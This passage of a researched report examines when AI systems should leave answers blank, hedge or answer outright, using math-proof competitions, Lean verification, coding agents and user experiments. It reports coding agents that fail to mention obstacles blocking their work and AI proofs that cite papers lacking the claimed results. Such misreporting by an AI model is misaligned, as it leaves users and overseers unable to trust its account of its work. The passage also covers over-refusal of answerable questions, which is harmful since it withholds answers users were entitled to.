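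Ten wrong proofs are too few to show that the stricter method is safe for open problems. A verifier that passed a quarter of wrong proofs would have about a 6% chance of rejecting all ten. If Sun's method passed 5% of wrong proofs and 2% of attempts were right, only about 23% of the proofs it passed would be right.

### First Proof's later rounds

In June 2026, First Proof's organizers ran a second test themselves, with ten new problems, four AI systems and 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems produced 39 of a possible 40 submissions. Together they solved seven of the ten problems, counting proofs that needed at most minor revisions, but no single system solved more than six.

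This round provides little evidence about abstention, because the systems hardly used it. OpenAI prompted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which gave it no way to report failure. Momus, a system from Princeton, submitted a solution to problem 2 that it described as only partial. The only blank answer came from ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which returned nothing for problem 6 because its calls to OpenAI's model kept timing out.

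A software fault can look like a considered judgment. In a trace from *Viva La Vida* (2026), two of three verifiers rejected a proof for mathematical reasons, while the third returned only an error message. The software recorded all three as rejections, so the result looked unanimous. Withholding an unchecked proof is sensible, but the user should be able to see that one check never happened.

The referees noticed that AI-written proofs often gave routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Such proofs take especially long to reject, because a reader can spend hours on correct but unimportant steps before reaching the gap. Some proofs also cited papers that didn't contain the results attributed to them.

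False proofs were also expensive to produce. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system solved six problems, at a cost of about $350 per problem. By the organizers' figures, $1,945 of its $3,186 bill was for the three submissions that didn't pass, including $951 for problem 4, on which no system made substantial progress.

High spending might therefore have been a useful warning. Giving up on any problem once its cost reached $320 would have stopped all three failures and lost only one of the six correct proofs. But this cut-off was chosen after seeing nine results, so its success could easily be luck. Also, Aletheia's most expensive problem in the first round was number 7, which version B solved.

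The third round, in October 2026, is a better test. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a blank scored 0. Only Siege, Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 5.5, appears to have used the option, leaving five problems blank. The table uses the counts of correct proofs in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) and, for simplicity, treats every other submission as completely wrong.

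| System | Right | Wrong | Empty | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −14 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −30 |

Solving more problems mattered most here. ProofCouncil beats Siege at any penalty, because it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra also beats Siege until the penalty passes 4, and by then both score well below 0. This is good evidence that a cautious system is not always the better choice in research mathematics.

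Siege may still have been right to decline, given what it could solve. It scored 1 at *L* = 1, and would have scored −4 if it had submitted wrong proofs for the five problems it left blank. It beat MerLean, which solved one more problem but submitted six failed proofs. Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model, would have scored 10 points higher if it had submitted nothing.

A reported failure can also show where to spend more effort. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes another system, Ansatz, that attempted the same ten problems. It had two left when its time ran out, so its operators removed the time limit and resumed work on just those two. It then solved one of them. (A language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers, but no referees reviewed its proofs.)

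### When a computer can check the proof

All of these calculations change if checking takes almost no effort. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a program checks every step of a proof and rejects false proofs. The verifier's precision is therefore 100%, even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

If 2% of attempts succeed and each costs $10 in computing, a correct proof costs $500 on average, and nobody has to read the 49 failures that come with it. Doubling the success rate would halve that cost. A model that could predict its failures would also save some computing, but it would not be needed to protect anyone from a false proof. Solving ability therefore matters most, because the error penalty is close to 0.

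*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for proving that programs behave correctly. When the proof checker Coq rejected a proof, Aria passed the error message to an agent, which revised the proof and tried again until Coq accepted it or the attempts ran out. The run took about 16 days, and a person only had to start it.

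Formal checking now covers much harder mathematics. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Andrew Wiles's original proof had taken months to verify by hand. As formal proofs become easier to produce, the option to decline should become less useful in mathematics.

Not every problem can readily be stated in Lean, though. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems stated in Lean, can include only conjectures that use definitions from Mathlib (Lean's main library) or short additions to it. In newer areas of mathematics, somebody may have to write the definitions first.

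Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the question a mathematician meant to ask. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 its model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A mismatch could produce a valid proof of the wrong result, as happened with many of Aletheia's Erdős solutions. Still, comparing two statements usually takes far less time than checking a long proof.

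The other 58% of OpenAI's results, more than 200 of them, still needed human readers. Those readers had 372 results to consider instead of about 4,000 attempts because OpenAI left out the rest. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

### Obstacles that coding agents don't mention

Most software is easier to check than a handwritten proof but harder to check than a Lean proof. Tests can run in seconds, but they only cover what somebody thought to check. If 10% of an agent's patches for a hard bug are right, and every right patch and a quarter of the wrong ones pass the tests, only about 31% of the passing patches are right.

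Users often can't realistically read all the code an agent produces. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions a tester who used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 1,360 hours to read it. The user therefore depends heavily on the agent's account of what it did and couldn't do.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Reporting the missing file tells the user which part of the task the agent left undone, so the user doesn't assume that the work is complete.

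Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and an obstacle blocks 10 of them. If it always reports the obstacle, the user can deal with those 10 and accept the other 90. If it stays silent about half of them, the user receives 95 tasks that look finished, five of which are not, and has to inspect all 95 to find those five. At 20 minutes per task, that takes almost 32 hours, or more than six hours for each hidden failure. When an agent doesn't reliably report failure, the user therefore has to spend time checking even the tasks it completed.

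Developers can partly fix this without making the model better at programming. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Anthropic has added impossible tasks to its alignment tests for Claude. Developers can use such tasks to check whether an agent admits that it failed.

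## How people respond to hedges and empty answers

The harm done by a wrong answer and the value of an empty answer both depend on what the reader does next. Several experiments have measured how readers respond.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the web. One group saw no AI replies. The other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For the first of these three groups, the replies had no hedges. For the second, half of the replies included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and for the third, half included an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…".

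Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often than those who saw no hedges (74.8% vs. 80.9%) and were more accurate (72.8% vs. 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The first-person hedges probably helped in part by making people more careful in general. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, participants in the first-person-hedge group still got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

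The fourth group did best, with 74.2% right, and nearly always searched the web. Its results are a rough guide to what happens when a system leaves every answer empty, and they make it possible to estimate the error penalty from readers' behaviour.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the system was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Implied *L* | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply, from a system that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.0 | 75% |
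| Reply with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.1 | 53% |
| No reply | 77.9% | 64.7% | | |

Compared with no reply, a right answer stated without a hedge raised accuracy by 10.6 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 31.7, three times as much. With a hedge, the two effects were nearly equal in size. By these figures, an answer that is 60% likely to be right is better withheld than stated plainly, but giving it with a hedge is slightly better than withholding it.

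The estimates come from an exploratory analysis and have wide margins of error. Also, the people who saw no replies had not watched a system decline to answer. Microsoft, where four of the paper's five authors worked, suggests first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

### What readers infer from wording and length

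Readers are poor at detecting a model's uncertainty when the wording doesn't express it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities.

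| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the readers.

Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUROC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who asks a model to justify its answers may therefore also increase people's trust in the wrong ones.

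Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write low-, medium- and high-confidence versions of their explanations, then kept only the readers' estimates for versions that matched the model's actual confidence. In this simulation, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their choices were no more accurate. Most lacked specialist knowledge, so they could recognize a doubtful answer but couldn't replace it. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their answers.

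How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses. An answer that almost nobody relies on is close to an empty one, so a developer who uses the strongest hedges everywhere may lose most of the value of the right answers.

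Percentages are more precise, but readers disagree about what they measure. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, which would make checking unnecessary.

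The researchers then tested confidence labels, percentages and source information on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. These indicators slightly affected how people judged a reply, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the reply was correct. People were sceptical of medical replies regardless of the indicator.

### Wrong answers please people more than blanks

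In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how people react to true answers, false answers and refusals. Each of 599 participants rated 18 replies to general questions. One group saw nine true replies and nine false ones. The other groups saw either two or four refusals among the 18, with the rest split evenly between true and false replies.

Participants rated the false replies as less accurate than the true ones but more satisfying than refusals. On a five-point scale, unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2, and false replies scored roughly a point and a half higher, based on the published differences. This is evidence that training on human preferences can reward guessing over declining, and it is more direct than the evidence from studies of hedged replies.

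When there were two refusals, giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Explanations seem to make occasional refusals more acceptable, but people may soon tire of hearing explanations.

Refusals also didn't make people trust the system's other answers more. Nahar and colleagues interpret this to mean that people didn't see caution as a sign of good judgment. In this experiment, though, participants had no reason to trust the remaining answers more, because half of those answers were false in every group. A real filter should remove more wrong answers than right ones, and users might notice over time that the remaining answers are more accurate.

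Neither Nahar and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues compared leaving an answer empty with giving the answer and marking it as low-confidence. That comparison would be the most useful for a developer choosing between the two.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can also accept an answer that a model should have withheld when they would otherwise have said "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

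In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments without payment for accuracy, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised the average from 30 to 76 out of 100.

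In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, a penalty of *L* = 1. The table shows the results for paid participants in one of these experiments, where every question came with a reminder of the payments.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 27% | 32% | 41% | −3 cents |
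| With AI | 16% | 76% | 8% | −36 cents |

Payment led people with access to the AI to consult it less and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without access. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. If a chatbot had usually been right about films before, trusting it again would be reasonable. The experiments therefore don't show that people defer too much to a generally reliable system, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested one. The experiments do show how much harm a system can do by answering when it should decline. None of them included an AI that said "I don't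 know", so it is still unclear whether people would then decline to answer too.

### Withhold the answer or hedge it?

Yona and colleagues argue for hedging. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, withholding them all avoids 40 errors but also loses 60 right answers. The model could instead give all 100 and mark them as uncertain, much as a doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a possibility that needs testing. This works only if the hedges vary with the model's actual uncertainty, because readers can't tell which answers to doubt when every answer is hedged.

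A stated probability lets readers who need different levels of confidence before acting make different decisions about the same answer. If a reader understood the probability and always acted on it, an answer with an accurate probability would never be worse than an empty answer, apart from the time spent reading it.

The case for withholding a doubtful answer is that real readers don't reliably discount a hedged one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a hedged wrong answer were right 52% of the time, compared with about 65% for people who saw no answer. A hedge also depends on people checking the answer. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people by a company that sells security software, 35.5% of users said they rarely or never check replies that sound confident. A mild hedge may not change that habit.

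Hedging suits readers who can easily test a suggestion or who want several possibilities, such as a programmer looking for the cause of a bug or a doctor deciding which test to order. Withholding an answer is better when the reader will probably act without checking, when checking takes days, as with a long proof, or when an almost correct answer is useless, as with the MD5 hash in OpenAI's Model Spec. It is also better when another program will use the answer, because a database field for a date can't hold "I'm not sure". If the system can store a probability alongside the date, this problem mostly disappears.

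Neither approach catches errors that the model makes with full confidence. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can fix them.

Everyday questions about rules and benefits often need a different kind of caution, about whether an answer is current and where it applies. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, analyses their replies to 22 questions, from simple facts to topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many replies were reliable, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

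An empty answer would withhold useful information in these cases, and "I'm 70% sure" would be hard to use. A reader in Scotland needs to know that a rule applies only in England, and someone claiming a benefit needs to know the date of the figure. A caveat that names the limit of an answer shows the reader what to check. Full Fact also found inconsistencies over time, which most users would miss because they ask only once. A developer could repeat questions to find unstable answers and then flag them.

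### What unnecessary blanks cost

Users lose out whenever a model declines a question it could have answered correctly. Nahar and colleagues cite a result from HalluLens, a hallucination test, in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

How much people lose when a system gives no answer depends on how else they can get one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without AI replies got 77.9% right on the questions that the system answered correctly, about 11 points below people who saw its plain replies. Those without replies also spent less time on each question, 1.6 minutes compared with 2.1, perhaps because they had no AI reply to read and check. The lack of an answer was therefore a fairly small loss for people who could search the web for a simple medical fact. The loss would be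 much larger if they had no other source, or if the task was to write a program.

Some users lose more than others when a model's low-confidence answers are withheld. For one model in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, confidence helped predict which answers were right on applied subjects but was no better than chance on natural science. If a developer used that confidence to withhold 40% of the science answers, users would lose about 40% of the right ones and still receive most of the wrong ones. Users with applied questions would lose far fewer right answers for the same reduction in errors. An average over all subjects would not show this difference.

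The same could happen across languages if a model's confidence is less informative in some than in others. Readers' reactions may also vary by language, but the experiments by Kim, Steyvers, Nahar and Marcoccia's groups provide little evidence on this because almost all their participants were in the United States.

### Would users leave?

A company might reasonably worry that people will abandon a chatbot that often says it doesn't know, and there is some evidence for this. Besides the low satisfaction with refusals, Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges reduced people's stated desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Nahar and colleagues found that people with a strong need for definite answers gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused to answer. These people were also worse at distinguishing false replies from true ones, so refusals may be most useful to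 the users most likely to object to them.

The best evidence against the worry comes from the same experiment. On average, participants gave all the systems similar overall ratings, whether the systems refused 0%, 11% or 22% of questions. The rating combined 13 items, including trust, usefulness and intention to use the system again. People can apparently dislike individual refusals without thinking much less of the system. But the sessions lasted about 17 minutes, and 22% is far below the 63% of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5-mini left unanswered. Those questions were unusually hard, however. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone would switch to another chatbot.

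Yona and colleagues reply that expressions of doubt needn't be intrusive. A model can flag one date in a long answer or one line of a program and state the rest plainly. This works well in long answers, but it doesn't help much when the user asked only for the doubtful date.

Users may not leave a chatbot that misleads them. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a confident wrong answer would probably end their use of AI, but people don't always do what they predict. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, finds that trust in the AI industry has fallen since October 2025 while reported use has kept rising. ChatGPT was the most used tool in a survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, although it came second from bottom in the organisation's tests, with an overall score of 64%.

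If people keep using chatbots they distrust, a company may lose few customers by letting its model guess. This weakens the claim that the market will reward a more careful model, but it doesn't support the claim that careful models drive users away. A company could test the second claim by giving similar groups of users models that abstain at different rates and counting how many are still using the product months later.
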